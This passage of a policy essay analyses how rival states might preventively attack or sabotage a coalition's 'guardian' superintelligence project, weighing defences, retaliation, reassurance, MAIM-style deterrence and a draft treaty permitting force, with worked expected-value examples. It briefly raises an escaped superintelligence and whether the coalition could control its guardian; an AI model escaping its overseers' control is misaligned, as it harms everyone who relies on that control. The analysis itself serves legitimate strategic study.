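A more serious problem is that new defences can give a rival a reason to attack before they are finished. Suppose the rival's leaders see a 20% chance that the project is a real danger, and an attack now would work 90% of the time. Attacking now is worth about 3.6 to them, after subtracting their expected losses from the attack. Waiting until they know whether the danger is real is worth about 7.9, because they would then attack only if they had to, so they wait. But if the builder is about to finish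 defences that would cut the attack's chance of success to 20%, waiting is worth only 0.9, so they attack now.

Mueller thinks most protective measures need not alarm a rival, because they add little offensive power. That is probably right for ordinary data centres, but the argument is less reassuring for a guardian, because the defences would protect what the rival fears. A coalition could reduce this problem by improving security early, while rivals still see little danger. If the leaders in the example saw only a 5% danger, attacking now would leave them worse off by 3.2, even if the defences were nearly finished. Once a coalition had announced a guardian, it might be too late to improve security quietly.

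The "preempt" part of this approach means disabling a rival's weapons before it can use them. Much of this would amount to preventive attack by the builder. Such an attack could start the war the builder was trying to avoid, and would confirm the rival's fears about what a guardian would do.

### Retaliation

Threatening to retaliate can take fewer resources than protecting the project, because the builder has to carry out the threat only if it fails to deter an attack. The United States already has armed forces that can retaliate. But a threat to destroy the attacker's AI would hardly deter a state that is losing the race. The builder would have to threaten something the attacker values more, and the attacker is less likely to believe a harsher threat.

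Mueller describes several ways to make a threat more believable, all with drawbacks. Leaders can commit themselves publicly, but American and Russian leaders have often failed to follow through in the past decade. They can draw an exact red line, but the attacker then knows how far it can safely go. They can also put likely targets near civilians, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. MAIM's supporters recommend the opposite, building data centres far from cities.

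A saboteur might stay hidden, unlike a state that bombed American data centres. Suppose a covert attack has a one-in-five chance of removing a 20% danger, which makes it worth 2 to the attacker. The builder threatens a punishment that the attacker would count as a loss of 10. If the builder has a 30% chance of identifying the attacker and then a 50% chance of carrying out the threat, the expected punishment is only 1.5, so the attack goes ahead. Doubling the chance of identification raises the expected punishment to 3, which is enough to deter the attack. Better attribution is therefore one of the safest investments a builder can make, because it doesn't threaten anyone who leaves the project alone.

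A coalition could also threaten to punish an attacker once the guardian was finished. The threat would be credible, because the coalition could then carry it out with little effort or risk. But every excluded state would learn from it that the coalition was willing to use the guardian against governments, which would give them a stronger reason to stop anyone from finishing it.

### Reassurance

The builder can offer to share technology with outsiders, do research with them or show them what it is doing. Mueller thinks even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing somewhat, if Chinese leaders expected America's partners to restrain it. He adds that rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well.

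He also advises the leader in the race not to exaggerate what AGI could do, but companies have a strong incentive to do so because it attracts investment. A guardian coalition would have a similar difficulty, because it would probably have to tell its own taxpayers that the project was decisive, and excluded states would hear this too.

The hardest part is making reassurance last once the builder is dominant, which is the usual commitment problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They conclude that this would be very difficult if the rivals are sure the United States will get the advantage and would want to use it.

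Making sacrifices to show peaceful intent does not help in that case. An aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it can dominate everyone afterwards. It will therefore make any sacrifice that a peaceful government would make, so rivals cannot tell the two apart by their sacrifices. A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Damage to the government's reputation is probably too small a penalty, since a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need other states to trust it.

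Intentions can also change. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds back only if

p ≤ c/V

where p is the chance that a peaceful government turns aggressive before it gains the advantage, c is what a preventive war would cost the rival, and V is what the rival would lose by being dominated. With the earlier figures, c averages 5.45 and V is 50, so the rival will tolerate a chance of about 11%. That is a demanding standard for a coalition of democracies, which could change governments several times before the guardian was ready.

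The conditions are much easier to meet when rivals are unsure what the project will achieve. In an earlier example, an excluded state faced a danger of 12.5%, slightly above the 11% at which an attack became worthwhile. That figure was based on a 50% chance that the owner of a decisive advantage would use it to end the state's independence. If signals of restraint cut that chance to 40%, the danger would fall to 10% and the state would not attack. If the advantage were certain, the same signals would leave the danger at 40%. Restraint also need not be permanent if the rival expects to catch up.

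Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, such as writing respect for sovereignty into AI systems' instructions and giving Congress more say over first strikes. They also consider stronger measures that are far from current policy. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a dominant United States might take the chips back by force. It could also build "active shields", weapons that physically cannot fire until someone else attacks, although rivals would have to check that it had no ordinary weapons in reserve.

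A guardian could not be purely an active shield, because its job would include stopping dangerous AI projects in countries that had attacked nobody. The coalition therefore could not promise that the guardian would never act first, only that it would act for a single purpose. Outsiders would find that promise much harder to verify than a claim that a weapon cannot leave its owner's territory.

Promises of restraint would also not reassure a state that fears the guardian itself more than it fears the coalition that owns it. Delaney thinks an escaped superintelligence would be no better for China than American domination. To reassure such a state, the coalition would have to show that it could control the guardian.

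### Why protection conflicts with deterrence by sabotage

Protecting a project undermines MAIM, the regime Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, because MAIM works only if rivals can disable each other's projects. A well-defended data centre has much the same effect as a perfect missile defence would have under mutual assured destruction. It removes the rival's means of stopping the owner, even if the owner built it only for safety.

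Mueller says that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters attack and the vulnerability that reassures rivals. He adds that deliberate vulnerability would be hard to arrange in the United States. The industry is large and many of its parts have backups. Private companies own most of it, so the government would have to persuade them to leave weaknesses that a foreign power could exploit.

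A guardian coalition also has to choose whether to protect the project. If it doesn't, any capable excluded state has a veto over the project. Protection would remove that veto, but the excluded states may act before the defences are complete.

A possible compromise is to block easy, covert sabotage but leave large sites exposed to open attack. Only a government alarmed enough to risk retaliation would then interfere, and the coalition would know who had done it. But this would remove the lower rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder. A frightened government would have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles, so attacks would probably be rarer but more dangerous.

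### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr would settle the conflict in favour of protection. His alternative to MAIM, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its AI industry and wider society much harder to disrupt. He considers this last part the most important. It would also help against terrorists and AI accidents, which he expects to be more pressing dangers than a sudden bid for domination.

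He does not expect the promises alone to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. Root's game models support this caution. In the simplest one, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Repeating the game made the competition worse, although repetition often helps players cooperate.

Mazarr wants resilience to provide something like the guaranteed retaliation of the Cold War, but the analogy is only partly convincing. A hidden submarine lets a state punish an attacker but does not by itself let it defeat everyone else. A well-protected AI project might, if superintelligence brought a decisive advantage. If progress is as gradual and uneven as Mazarr expects, two protected projects can coexist. But he accepts that a single profound threshold could change that, and a guardian coalition would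 be trying to cross one. The coalition's mandate would also prevent it from sincerely making his first promise.

Frelinger and Mueller offer a related strategy, "AGI Rideout", meant to work whatever course AI progress takes. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Its priority would be to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible.

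The second part may be even more useful to an excluded state than to the leader, because a state that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it. A builder might therefore want outsiders to have good defences. But defences that protect a country from coercion might also help it hide a forbidden AI project, which would be a problem for a guardian coalition.

### A treaty that permits force

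A more ambitious option is to ban superintelligence for everyone, at least for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft of such a treaty. The United States and China would lead it. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Anyone who owned more than 16 top-end chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

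Article XII permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member could take them, alone and without prior approval, against another member or a country outside the treaty. The member would need "credible evidence" that the target was violating the treaty by working towards superintelligence, or was about to. Force would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, after measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

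These limits are stricter than anything that governed the attacks on Iran, but they have large gaps. The draft article does not define credible evidence. A state can skip the milder measures in an emergency or when time is short, and almost any suspected intelligence explosion would qualify. The draft gives a suspected member only five days to explain itself. The deadline is short so that others will be more willing to wait for a ruling before they act, but the draft does not require them to wait.

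Bombing a site would also be easier than inspecting it. A special inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site. The United States could respond by attacking the site, and as a Council member it would then help judge its own attack.

Scher and colleagues spell out the right to use force because they think the threat of force is central to making the treaty work, and because explicit rules can limit abuse. The argument is reasonable where the target is weak. If the United States and China both supported enforcement, most other governments would doubt they could finish a secret project and might never start one. Members would also have less reason to race, since the treaty would bind their rivals.

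Between nuclear powers, the treaty could make attack more or less likely. Suppose the promise not to retaliate persuades leaders that the chance of nuclear retaliation is 5% instead of 10%. They would then attack a project if they thought its chance of being dangerous was above about 6%, rather than 11%. A project they gave an 8% chance of being dangerous would be safe from attack without the treaty but not with it, unless inspections lowered their estimate below 6%. So authorizing force makes attacks on innocent projects more likely unless the inspections are good enough to clear them.

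The promise not to retaliate is also doubtful. It would not bind a country outside the treaty, and a nuclear-armed member might ignore it once bombs were falling on its territory. An attack could also end inspections, as the strikes on Iran largely did, making it hard for the coalition to verify that the danger had passed. The draft would let the attacker decide for itself when to stop, and it might decide to keep bombing.

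Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a treaty leaves AI chips in existence, a country that broke it might build superintelligence quickly with the chips it already had. Other countries would then be under pressure to act fast. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more, and nobody would have to attack on early suspicion. Scher and colleagues chose the milder option of keeping the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI, trusting that verification and political will would be enough.

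A coalition that built a guardian without the other members' consent would be a target under this treaty, even if the guardian's mandate were protective. But one possible condition for lifting the ban is a cautious AI project under global monitoring. If a guardian were built that way, the United States and China could monitor it from the inside, and far fewer states would have a reason to attack it. Those two governments would first have to agree on what it was allowed to do.
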